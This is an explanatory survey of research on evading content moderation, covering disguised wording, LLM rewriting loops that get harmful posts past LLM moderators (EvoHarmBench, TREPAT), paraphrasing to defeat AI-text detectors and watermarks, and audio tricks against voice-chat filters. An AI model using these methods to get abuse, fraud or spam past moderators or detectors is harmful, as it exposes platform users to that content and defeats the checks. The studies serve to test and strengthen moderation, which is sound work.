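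Shrinking or blurring the picture can make the small text unreadable, so only the large letters remain. An attacker could then put abuse in the small text inside a friendly large word, so the filter has to check both the small text and the large letters. Errors in reading the picture would also affect people who haven't disguised anything, especially if they use decorative fonts.

Berezin and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 to read ASCII art, which cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 35% on the smaller of two versions and to 18% on the larger. The models learned to read new fonts, but the training helped much less with new phrases, and most of the messages a filter checks are not in its training data. On the two special fonts, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time against the larger version.

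Converting text to sounds by adding Pinyin catches some homophones, but not lookalike letters or code words. It can also make harmless text look suspicious. Without tone marks, the sentence about the sheltered building has the same Pinyin as the insult, so someone describing a real building could trigger the filter. In the RedNote test, Pinyin added two or three false alarms among 250 harmless comments. All 250 contained a substitution, so the test doesn't measure how often Pinyin would cause false alarms on ordinary posts.

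*Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) describes a more selective method for Chinese. It searches a post for anything that sounds like an entry in a list of toxic words, then uses a language model to discard matches that make sense as harmless text. The second step is meant to protect people who use the harmless word, but the sheltered building example would be hard to judge, since its literal meaning also makes sense. The method also can't find insults that aren't on the list.

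**Updating word lists.** Platforms learn new codes. When the interviewers searched TikTok for their 70 terms in 2022, two terms for suicide and one for cannabis returned no videos, only reminders of the rules or the number of a crisis helpline. Daniel Klug, who co-wrote an early study of algospeak, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon recognizes a new spelling, and people then move to other words, images or gestures.

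Training a classifier on known terms has the same limitation. Firoozfar and colleagues trained two classifiers on some of their posts and tested them on posts collected with different search terms. Both labeled only about 68% of the test posts correctly. The classifiers were much simpler than the language models, so new vocabulary may explain only part of the gap in accuracy.

A list of blocked words also doesn't separate a word's coded use from its ordinary one. If a platform blocks "accountant", it blocks posts by real accountants too. Blocking a term with no ordinary meaning, such as "unalive", still removes posts by people trying to prevent suicide along with posts that threaten violence.

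## Language models that rewrite posts until a moderator passes them

A person who disguises a post has to think of a disguise and test whether it works. Researchers have written programs that do both. Early ones swapped single words for synonyms. Newer ones use a language model, which can reword whole sentences and try again when a moderator rejects them.

### One synonym at a time

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a synonym attack that needs the classifier's confidence score but not its parameters. The program deletes each word of a text in turn and records how far the score falls, to find which words the decision depends on. Starting with the most influential word, it looks up words of similar meaning and discards any that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much by an automatic measure. It submits the text with each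 remaining candidate. If none changes the decision, it keeps the one that lowered the score most and moves on to the next word.

One target was BERT, a Google language model that researchers adapt to classify text. On short film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86% to 11.5% by replacing about one word in six. When the program replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68%. Much of the attack's strength therefore comes from choosing which words to replace.

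Finding a rewrite that passes takes many queries. The attack on BERT needed an average of 166 for a 20-word film review and 4,403 for an 885-word news article, and a platform would probably notice somebody submitting thousands of versions of one article. The news articles came from a test of fake-news detection, in which the researchers found it much easier to make a real article look fake than to make a fake one look real, which is what a propagandist would need.

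Studies also disagree about how many of the altered texts kept their meaning. In Jin and colleagues' test of TextFooler, two judges compared 100 altered film reviews with the originals, and the average similarity was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. But TextFooler mostly failed once Morris and colleagues imposed stricter checks. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, studied four word-replacement attacks on BERT and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. They had people judge individual word swaps and used a probability calculation to combine the ratings. A review can stay recognisably negative with one wrong word in it, which may explain part of the disagreement.

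Reviews that Jin and colleagues altered to fool one classifier transferred poorly to two others, which still classified between 75% and 90% of them correctly.

### Rephrasing with fifty tries

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, allowed the attacker only 50 queries per text. They chose this limit because estimates of how many posts a day social networks allow one user range from 10 to 100. They presented their method, TREPAT, at the EMNLP language-processing conference in November 2025.

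TREPAT splits a text into short pieces and uses a small open language model to generate several rewordings of each. A complete rewording often changes more than necessary, so the program breaks it into separate edits. In one example, the model changed "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease" in a sentence about food prices. The program tries such edits singly and then in combination, keeps the versions that lower the classifier's score most, and generates new rewordings when it runs out of edits. A simpler version of TREPAT submits the complete rewordings.

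The researchers attacked four classifiers: an older recurrent network, BERT, and versions of Google's Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often BERT changed its decision within 50 queries. The comparison is with BERT-ATTACK, which replaces single words with suggestions from a language model:

| Type of text | Average length | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, separate edits | TREPAT, complete rewordings |
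|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda in single sentences | 24 words | 35% | 39% | 56% |
| Claims with evidence for checking them | 41 words | 31% | 44% | 64% |
| Rumours in Twitter threads | 320 words | 5% | 14% | 17% |
| Strongly partisan news | 709 words | 0% | 19% | 30% |

Like TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK first tests the effect of removing each word. On news articles this used up its queries, so it never succeeded. A modified version that picked words at random succeeded on 11% of the articles. A larger classifier was not reliably harder to fool. Complete rewordings fooled the 7-billion-parameter Gemma on 75% of the propaganda sentences, a higher rate than for BERT, but on only 23% of the news articles.

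Complete rewordings succeeded more often partly because they changed more. On propaganda, they scored 0.54 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the original, compared with 0.71 for separate edits. Two linguists also compared successful texts from TREPAT's separate edits, or possibly its rewordings, with those from the best rival method. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's as closer in meaning 64% to 75% of the time. These comparisons don't show how many texts kept their meaning. BERT-ATTACK turned a mythical horse's eight legs into six, which changes the claim and possibly the correct answer. TREPAT once deleted a football team's name from the evidence for a claim about that team.

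TREPAT needs the classifier's score to guide its search, but a user normally learns only whether the platform accepted a post. Przybyła and colleagues say they designed it this way so that a platform could use the method to test its own filter but outsiders couldn't use it directly. They also found that the language models often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, which strayed too far from the original to be useful.

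### Twelve rounds of feedback

Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba tested LLM moderators in *EvoHarmBench*. They gave the attacker more help by letting it learn from the moderators' replies.

The study began with 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social and local-service platforms. All had got past a platform's moderation before users reported them, and all already used some disguise, such as homophones or code words. Five professional moderators labelled the posts, with two working independently on each post and a third checking the result. The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: advertising that steers readers to outside contacts, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam.

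The researchers grouped the posts into 229 clusters, each with 5 to 25 posts that had a similar purpose and disguise. For each cluster, the attacker looks for one set of rewriting instructions that works on all the posts. In every round, a language model rewrites the posts according to the current instructions. The moderator then blocks or passes each rewrite and gives a reason. Another model compares the rewrite with the original and rates from 1 to 5 how recognisable the harmful intent still is. A third model reads the verdicts, reasons and ratings and proposes new instructions, which the attacker adopts only if they score higher on the same posts. The search ends after 12 rounds. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for all three of the attacker's roles, partly because it is less cautious than the models under test.

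The score for a cluster combines the two aims:

score = the average, over all posts, of passed × intent, where intent = (rating − 1) / 4

Here "passed" is 1 if the moderator let the rewrite through and 0 if it didn't. For the final attack success rate, a rewrite counts if it passed and its intent is at least 0.5, which means a rating of 3 or more. An invented cluster of four posts shows how this works:

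| Moderator's verdict | Rating | Intent | Passed × intent | Counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 5 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Passed | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Passed | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Blocked | 5 | 1 | 0 | No |

The score is 1.5 / 4, or 0.375, and the success rate is 50%. The third rewrite scores 0 because it passes the moderator only by having nothing harmful left in it.

Jian and colleagues tested seven leading large models as moderators, first on the posts as people had written them and then under attack:

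| Moderator | Missed as submitted | Missed after rewriting, with intent recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The success rate rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off. Abusive posts were the hardest to get past the moderators, with an average success rate of 63%, and pornographic posts were the easiest, at 92%. Individual moderators varied more between categories. GPT-5.5, for example, missed 98% of the rewritten gambling and fraud posts but 47% of the abusive ones. Three much smaller open models missed about 91% of rewritten posts overall, whether or not the researchers had trained them further on moderation data.

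The paper also lists the ten most vulnerable clusters. In one cluster of posts promoting gambling sites, the moderators caught every post before rewriting but missed 86% afterward. These cluster figures need some caution, because the highest for any pornography cluster is 88%, below the paper's 92% average for the whole category.

### Reading the 80% figure

The test contains only posts that had already escaped moderation, so neither average estimates how much harmful material a platform misses in normal use. Rewriting raised the miss rate by 42 percentage points on these posts, which are unusually difficult to catch.

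The instructions to the moderators also made them lenient. For every category, the researchers told them to block a post only on clear evidence and otherwise pass it, so as not to remove harmless posts. Jian and colleagues argue correctly that this leniency can't by itself explain the increase, since the instructions were the same before and after rewriting. But leniency could still have made the attack more effective, because under this rule a rewriter can help a post pass by making its meaning less certain. A stricter rule might have reduced the gap, though it would also have removed more harmless posts.

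The test contains no harmless posts, so it can't measure how many a moderator would wrongly block. A moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score of 0%. The ranking of the seven models may therefore partly reflect how readily each one blocks doubtful posts, and a platform couldn't choose among them on this evidence alone.

The attacker also had advantages that an ordinary user lacks. Platforms rarely explain a decision in as much detail as these moderators did, and the attacker could use every explanation. A cluster contains 22 posts on average, so 12 rounds require more than 260 submissions, compared with the 50 that Przybyła and colleagues allowed. Jian and colleagues measured the final success rate on the same posts that guided the search. They present the finished instructions as reusable but don't report testing them on new posts of the same kind.

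The rating of intent is the weakest part of the measurement. The rating model is given both the original post and the rewrite, but a reader on a platform would see only the rewrite. When an advertisement contains contact details, a rewrite rated 3 still counts as a success, even though a reader would need considerable reasoning to recover them and many people would scroll past instead.

The researchers checked the ratings against human judgement on 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator. People judged whether each one still conveyed the original harmful intent:

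| Automatic rating of intent | People saw harm | People saw no harm |
|---|---|---|
| High enough to count (272 rewrites) | 228 (84%) | 44 (16%) |
| Too low to count (166 rewrites) | 128 (77%) | 38 (23%) |

The automatic rating agreed with people on 61% of the rewrites. Labelling every rewrite harmful would have matched people's judgments on 81%, as Jian and colleagues acknowledge. If 16% of the counted successes are also wrong in the main test, the average success rate against the seven leading moderators falls from 80% to about 67%, still well above the 38% for the posts as submitted.

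Jian and colleagues nevertheless call their success rate a conservative lower bound, because people also saw harm in most of the rewrites it excluded. Whether it is one depends on how common those rewrites are. The researchers drew equal numbers of high-rated and low-rated rewrites for the check, but in the main test only about 20% of rewrites failed for any reason, including being blocked. For the mistakes to cancel out, rewrites that passed the moderator with a low rating would have to make up about 17 of those 20 percentage points. The paper doesn't give the actual figure, so its success rate could be too high or too low.

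The human judges for EvoHarmBench apparently knew what each rewrite was supposed to mean. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, people instead had to find and type out the harmful words themselves. A similar test on EvoHarmBench would show how many of the rewrites their intended readers can still understand.

### Other moderators and other rewriters

An attacker may not be able to practise on the moderator that a platform actually uses. To test transfer, Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites built against each of three moderators and gave them to the other two without changing them. The table shows how many counted as successes:

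| Rewrites built against | GPT-5.5 as moderator | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as moderator | Gemini 3.1 Pro as moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (posts as submitted) | 31.7% | 36.2% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.6% | 50.3% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.7% | 72.3% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.8% | 52.5% | 75.0% |

The rewrites kept 66% to 73% of their success when they were tried on another moderator, but that ratio includes the posts, about a third, that got through without any rewriting. Compared with the posts as submitted, transferred rewrites raised the miss rate by 14 to 21 percentage points, and rewrites built against the same moderator raised it by 36 to 45. The comparison is rough because the first row covers all 5,002 posts. Practising on a different model therefore gave the attacker something like half the benefit, which is still a problem for a platform that keeps its choice of moderator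 secret.

The choice of rewriter made a larger difference. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time when DeepSeek filled all three of the attacker's roles. The rate fell to 39.9% with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, and to 12.3% with GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 failed mostly by refusing, writing a harmless version or returning a warning, which it did for 79% of the requests. In another 8%, Gemini blocked the rewrite or the rewrite had lost the post's intent. About 60% of the rewrites GPT-5.5 did attempt were therefore successful. The replacement also changed which model rated the intent, so stricter ratings may account for some of the fall in the success rate.

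Gemini missed 37.1% of the posts without any rewriting. Twelve rounds of rewriting with Qwen3-32B therefore gained the attacker less than three percentage points, and rewriting with GPT-5.5 was much less effective than submitting the posts unchanged. The 80% average comes from a single rewriting model that was capable and did not refuse. But attackers can pick whichever model works best, so GPT-5.5's refusals offer little protection while another capable model complies.

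### Hiding that a machine wrote the text

Some classifiers check whether a person or a machine wrote a text, regardless of its meaning. Schools use them to look for essays written by language models, and platforms to look for automated posts. Some detectors learn from examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since machine text tends to use likely words. A third kind looks for a watermark, a deliberate pattern in the generated text, made for example by favouring tokens from a secret list.

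Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, had a language model paraphrase machine-written passages up to five times in a row. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the detection rate for one watermark fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. People rated 70% of one model's paraphrases and 83% of another's at least 4 out of 5 for keeping the content.

One round of ordinary paraphrasing is now less effective against the better detectors. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine of them with DIPPER, a paraphraser from the 2023 study. At the same 1% threshold, a detector called Binoculars caught 74% of the original machine texts and 68% of the paraphrases. The paraphraser is itself a language model and leaves its own traces in the text. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut detection to 30%, because it swapped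 predictable words for less likely ones.

Shill and Nandi also altered the human-written texts, which most earlier studies had left unchanged. When they inserted invisible characters, one older detector flagged 98% of the human-written texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. The corresponding test for an LLM moderator would be to disguise harmless posts in the same ways as harmful ones and count how many harmless posts the moderator blocked.

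Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, used a detector to guide the paraphrase. As the language model writes, it proposes several possible next tokens. The program adds each one to the text so far, asks the detector how machine-like the result looks, and keeps the token that looks most human. The researchers tested eight detectors. These are the shares of machine text that five of them caught, at a threshold that flags 1% of human text, when a sixth detector guided the rewriting:

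| Detector | Unaltered | Ordinary paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE (learned from examples) | 77% | 62% | 14% |
| RADAR (trained to withstand paraphrasing) | 12% | 14% | 4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (measures predictability) | 32% | 33% | 0.3% |
| KGW watermark | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| Unigram watermark | 100% | 61% | 29% |

On average across all eight detectors, the guided paraphrase cut the detection rate by 88% relative to its original value, compared with 30% for ordinary paraphrasing. Some detectors had low rates to begin with, such as RADAR, which missed seven in eight machine-written texts before they were altered. GPT-4o, rather than human raters, scored the quality of the paraphrases and gave most of them 4 or 5 out of 5.

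Cheng and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers because good detectors all learn roughly what human writing looks like, so rewriting a text to resemble human writing and fool one detector also makes it look more human to the others.

### A limit on detection that moderation doesn't share

If machine writing became exactly like human writing, no detector could tell them apart. Sadasivan and colleagues worked out how well the best possible detector can do as the two become more similar:

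AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC that Lees and colleagues used. Here it is the probability that a detector scores a random machine-written text above a random human-written one. It is 1/2 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the two sources of text are. For any set of possible texts, each source has some probability of producing a text in that set, and TV is the largest difference between the two probabilities over all such sets. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. For example, if 40% of machine texts and 20% of human texts contain a certain phrase, and nothing else distinguishes them, TV is 0.2.

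The texts that a detector flags are also a collection, so the gap can't be larger than TV for them either:

share of machine texts caught ≤ share of human texts flagged + TV

With a TV of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second for every possible threshold. The highest curve that the limit allows starts at TV, rises in a straight line and stops at 1. Above it, within a square of area 1, is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the largest possible area is

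1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, this is 0.68, not far above guessing.

The formula doesn't give the value of TV for real text, and Sadasivan and colleagues describe it as hard to estimate. They give some evidence that it shrinks as language models improve. The limit is less strict when a detector can examine several texts from the same source, so an account with many posts is easier to judge than a single comment. According to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts grows. With ten independent texts in the example above, TV rises from 0.2 to about 0.51, and the largest possible AUROC rises from 0.68 to 0.88.

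The formula holds for any two sources of text, including harmful and harmless posts, but rewriting affects TV differently for those than for human and machine text. A person and a language model can write exactly the same sentence, in which case the correct label depends on something that isn't in the text. Paraphrasing can remove the traces of machine authorship and keep everything the author wanted to say, so TV can fall while the attack succeeds.

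The attack succeeds only if the rewritten post keeps its harmful meaning. If people can still tell rewritten posts from harmless ones, the set of posts they recognise as harmful separates the two sources, so TV stays close to 1. The formula then allows a nearly perfect moderator, though it doesn't show that anyone can build one. The high miss rates in EvoHarmBench show that current models fail to recognise meanings that people can recover, at least when those people know the original intent.

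Code words are a partial exception, because a harmless post and a coded one can have identical wording. A moderator given only the text can't tell them apart, but one that is also given the author's other posts or the replies may be able to.

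## Voice chat, where a speech recogniser feeds a text filter

In many online games, players talk to each other by voice. Other players hear an insult as soon as somebody says it, so the company can't hold it back for checking, as it can with a written comment. The company has to analyse the speech as it arrives and warn or ban the speaker afterwards. Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, carries millions of minutes of voice chat a day.

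One way to moderate voice chat is to run a speech recogniser and pass the transcript to a text filter, often the one the company already uses for typed messages. Another is to train a classifier that scores the audio for each kind of abuse, without a transcript. Some products combine the two. ToxMod, which Activision began testing in *Call of Duty* in August 2023, uses the transcribed words together with the speaker's emotion and volume, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (2025).

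Moderators can read and search a transcript, but producing one takes time. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) puts the delay at 180 to 220 milliseconds for a small version of Whisper, plus 50 to 100 for the text classifier. A transcript also leaves out tone of voice, so a sneering "well done" looks the same as a sincere one.

### How transcription errors reach the filter

Suppose people say 1,000 abusive things on an invented voice chat service. The recogniser transcribes 85% of them correctly and garbles the rest. The text filter catches 90% of the correct transcripts but only 20% of the garbled ones:

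recall = 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.765 + 0.03 = 79.5%

A perfect recogniser would raise recall to 90%, so ordinary transcription errors cost this service about ten percentage points. An attack could cost much more. Raina and colleagues' short sounds, which make Whisper end its transcript before the first word, emptied more than 97% of transcripts in their main test. If every abusive speaker emptied 97% of transcripts on the invented service, the filter would have only 30 left to check:

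recall = 0.03 × 0.795 ≈ 2.4%

A better text filter would hardly help, since even one that never missed anything could catch only 30 of the 1,000.

Real voice chat would probably be harder to mute. If the service splits speech at each pause and transcribes the pieces separately, the attacker has to repeat the sound before every piece. This is an inference, because Raina and colleagues tested audio files rather than a live service.

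*From Sound to Sense* (2026) measures how speech recognition errors affect a different task, finding objects in aerial images from spoken descriptions. The software found the right object 53.0% of the time with a weak recogniser and 80.8% with a well-trained one, close to the 81.0% it reached with the correct text. Models that worked directly from the sound reached 61% to 72%. The weak recogniser often lost the words that describe where an object is, which the software needed to identify it. Transcribing first therefore did almost no harm when the transcripts were good. But the well-trained recogniser only had to handle a limited vocabulary, and people in voice chat use slang, interrupt each other and have bad microphones.

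### Roblox's classifier

Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) explains that transcribing all the platform's voice chat would be too slow and need too much computing power. Roblox wanted a compact classifier that worked directly on sound, but it had almost no labelled recordings to train one on. To make the labels, it split voice chat at the pauses, transcribed the pieces with an open speech recogniser, and ran the transcripts through its text filter. The classifier then learned to predict the filter's labels from the sound. Human moderators labelled the test data.

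Roblox says the classifier is as accurate as the pipeline and much faster, but gives no figures for the comparison. Labels made this way also limit what a classifier can learn, because a clip is labelled harmless if the text filter misses a code word or if a threat depends on the tone of voice. Roblox later added human labels, which cover 29,000 hours of the speech used to train the third version.

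The company has published the parameters of all three versions, and recall has more than doubled in English:

| | Version 1 (2024) | Version 2 (2025) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| Training speech | 2,400 hours | over 100,000 hours | about 300,000 hours |
| English recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 31% | 58% | 68% |

The first version of Roblox's voice chat classifier had six labels: profanity, bullying, racism, dating and sexting, other violations, and no violation. Version 3 has eight: profanity, harassment, discrimination, sexual content, dating and romantic content, illegal or regulated content, requests for personal information, and disruptive audio. Roblox left disruptive audio out of the published evaluation.

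Roblox originally reported an average precision of 94.5% for version 1, which measures something different from the 31% recall. Average precision summarises the share of flags that are right across all possible thresholds, and 57% of the clips in that test broke a rule. The 31% comes from Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025), which used voice chat data and allowed only 1% of harmless clips to be flagged. Those conditions are much closer to the ones a platform faces.

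Version 3's recall varies widely by language. Roblox reports 75% for Polish and 70% for Thai, but only about 30% for Czech, Greek, Arabic and Hungarian. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) gives 61% for all languages together, weighted by their use on the platform.

Roblox also says that version 3's recall is 14% higher, in relative terms, than version 2's across the eight languages that both support. But in its published figures, recall rose only in English and fell in the other seven languages. In German, for example, it fell from 74% to 67%. The test clips seem to have changed, so version 3 may not be worse in those languages. The abusive share of the Portuguese test set, calculated from precision, recall and the false-positive rate, was about 9% for version 2 and 3% for version 3.

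By the same calculation, about 3% of the English clips in version 3's test were abusive, and 68% of version 3's flags were correct. In a community where 0.5% of clips are abusive, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

Roblox says that abuse reports per hour of speech fell by more than half in the United States after it launched the first version and began warning users. It doesn't describe a comparison group, so other changes on the platform may account for some of the fall.

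### Hearing words or hearing tone

A direct classifier can in principle use tone, but it may still rely mostly on words. Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, trained a Roblox classifier with transcripts as an extra aid. During training, they pulled its internal vector for each clip towards the vector that a text model gave the transcript. In use, the classifier needed only the sound. The table shows average precision on English voice chat:

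| Category | Share of test speech | Trained on sound only | Trained with transcripts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 64% | 93.8 | 95.4 |
| Racism | 11% | 66.3 | 77.3 |
| Bullying | 15% | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| Dating and sexting | 12% | 35.4 | 37.9 |

Random guessing would score roughly each category's share of the test, so the high figure for profanity is partly due to how common it was. Both versions did better on profanity and racism, which single words often reveal, than on bullying, which depends more on the meaning of the whole sentence. Transcripts helped in every category, and the researchers conclude that detecting abuse in speech depends mainly on meaning.

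*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports similar evidence from two language models that take in speech directly. When researchers removed the text-like information from the models' internal vectors, performance fell to almost nothing. A system without a written transcript may therefore still build something like one internally.

### MuTox and the comparison with transcripts

Most studies of voice moderation use private recordings, but *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) presents a data set from Meta that anyone can use. It has 20,000 short clips each in English and Spanish and about 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. Annotators marked a clip as toxic if it contained profanity, hate speech, pornographic language, or violent or bullying language. They also marked whether the toxicity came from particular words or from something else, such as an aggressive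 tone or a veiled threat. About 16% of the English clips and 19% of the Spanish ones were toxic.

The team trained a classifier that accepts either sound or text, and compared it with Detoxify, which accepts only text. Whisper made the transcripts. These are the AUC figures, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Language | MuTox classifier, sound | MuTox classifier, transcript | Detoxify, transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
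| English | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Spanish | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Dutch | 0.87 | 0.76 | not supported |
| Average, all 30 languages | 0.79 | 0.80 | not available |

On average, detecting toxicity from sound worked about as well as detecting it from transcripts, but transcripts were clearly better in English and Spanish, the languages with the most training data. The researchers suggest that differences in transcription quality might explain the variation between languages. The choice of clips probably favoured transcripts too, because the team found likely toxic clips by running text classifiers on written versions of the speech, so abuse conveyed only by the voice was less likely to be included. *ToxicTone* (2025), a collection of Mandarin speech, has labels for the source of the toxicity, which would make such cases easier to study.

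Sound may be more useful for finding the abusive part of a clip. In *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection* (2024), the transcription pipeline was more accurate at deciding whether a whole clip was hateful. But on human recordings, 57% of the moments that a direct model marked as hateful were hateful, compared with 32% for the pipeline. However, the direct model missed more of the hateful speech.

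### Accents, dialects and mentions of a group

For *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) relabelled 1,954 English and Spanish clips from MuTox and corrected the transcripts, 21% of which contained errors. The corrections made the text classifiers slightly more accurate overall, but hardly changed how often they wrongly flagged clips that mentioned a group, such as women or Muslims. Those false flags came mostly from the classifiers, as they did with Perspective.

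The MuTox classifier made fewer of these mistakes when it had the sound than when it had only a transcript. With only the transcript, its false-positive rate was higher for clips mentioning women than for clips mentioning no group, but with the sound it was lower. (Bell and colleagues say the version with sound also used the transcript, whereas the original paper describes it as using sound alone.) But that version also had the lowest F1 score of the four systems they tested, and a classifier that flags less will usually produce fewer false positives. Detoxify did well on group mentions without any sound, so using sound isn't the only way to reduce this error.

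Bell and colleagues cite research showing that speech recognisers make more errors for some accents and that text classifiers are too quick to flag African-American English, though they didn't test accents or dialects themselves. In a pipeline that combines the two, garbled transcripts could hide some speakers' abuse, while the filter's bias against a dialect could cause false alarms about harmless speech. A classifier that works directly on audio avoids transcription errors, but the networks that encode speech also work less well for some accents and ages. Roblox's published figures are broken down by language, so they don't show how the classifier treats different accents of English.

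### From text to speech and back

Many written disguises disappear when someone reads the message aloud. A Cyrillic lookalike letter, an invisible character or a word drawn in symbols has no sound of its own. A homophone sounds like the word it replaces, so the recogniser may well write the ordinary word, which the filter can detect. For the RedNote comment about a sheltered building, the recogniser could write either the disguised wording or the intended wording. These conclusions follow from how the systems work, and no experiment cited here tests them directly.

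Paraphrases and code words should still work in voice chat, because the speaker says the same words a writer would type. Analysing the sound directly would help detect them only if the voice hinted at the hidden meaning. Adding friendly words to dilute an insult should also still work.

Moderation software can also miss a harmful message because it is spoken, even when nobody has disguised it. In *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) made videos that either displayed a harmful sentence or had a synthetic voice say it. Commercial moderation services caught 94.7% of the written versions and 84.2% of the spoken ones. The comparison used only 20 sentences for each kind of harmful content.

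An audio perturbation is lost when a listener types out what she heard. But when a recogniser makes the transcript, any error the perturbation causes reaches every later step that uses the text, including the text filter, a moderator's list of cases and the record used for an appeal. *GhostPrefix* demonstrated this with a note-taking program that recorded a planted statement. A similar attack on a voice chat service might make an innocent player appear to have used a slur, though *GhostPrefix* didn't test this. A good reason to keep the recording is that a moderator can check the transcript against it.

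Classifying the audio directly, without a transcript, protects against some of these attacks. A direct classifier has no end-of-text token, so the sounds that mute Whisper by triggering that token would not work on it. But an attacker who knows the classifier's parameters could still use gradients to attack it, as AudioHijack did with models that take in sound directly. Roblox publishes its classifier's parameters, and its reports don't show how the model would perform against such an attack.

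### Sound effects and commercial services

Attackers in voice chat may not need gradients. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, collected 2,000 clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok that users seemed to have altered to get past moderation. They identified 14 kinds of alteration in these clips, such as changing the speed or pitch, adding echo, mispronouncing a word or breaking it up with pauses.

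Metamorphic testing means changing an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, then checking whether it does. The researchers took harmful clips that a service had already flagged, altered them and submitted them again. Three people who rated a sample of the altered clips almost always agreed that they were still toxic. The services' replies suggested that most of them transcribe the speech first:

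| Service | Altered clips missed, on average | Insults missed after a change of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Gladia (English) | 38.6% | 3.8% |
| AssemblyAI (English) | 18.3% | 1.1% |
| Baidu (Chinese) | 35.1% | 36.0% |
| Nextdata (Chinese) | 16.7% | 24.6% |
| Tencent (Chinese) | 51.1% | not tested |

(The paper's abstract describes the averages as maximums, but some single alterations exceeded them, so "average" is probably right.) The weaknesses differed between services. Moving the sound towards one stereo channel leaves the words perfectly clear, but it made Baidu miss half of the insults. It had no effect on the other three services tested on insults. Perhaps Baidu's software handled stereo recordings badly, in which case engineers could easily fix it.

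The team then retrained version 1 of Roblox's classifier on altered clips. Afterwards almost none of the alterations fooled it, though its accuracy on harmless clips fell slightly. The test used the same kinds of alteration as the training, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new sound effect.

### One message spread over several media

A post can also be harmful even if each part is harmless on its own. In 2023, Wang and colleagues took simple hateful sentences that name a group and insult it, and replaced one half with a picture or a spoken word, so that a viewer had to combine the two halves to get the meaning. They did the same for advertisements and pornography, and tested the November 2022 versions of services from Google, Amazon, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. They used only sentences that the service's text filter had flagged when they were written out in full.

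These are the shares of abusive videos that three of the services missed:

| Message split between | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and text | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| Picture and speech | not supported | 100% | 54% |
| Speech and text | not supported | 33% | 81% |

The same companies' services had caught 97.8% of 150 ordinary harmful images, so splitting the message caused most of these misses. A system that checks the picture, the caption and the soundtrack separately will find nothing wrong with any of them. Baidu's service did best when the message was split between speech and text. It may have combined the transcript with the words on screen, but the researchers couldn't inspect the software.

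Newer models take in text, images, sound and video together, which ought to help. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them as filters for requests to AI assistants, a different task from moderating posts. On one set of harmful requests, average recall was 86% for text, 90% for speech and 89% for images, so putting a request into speech no longer did much to hide it. For video alone, recall was only 42%.

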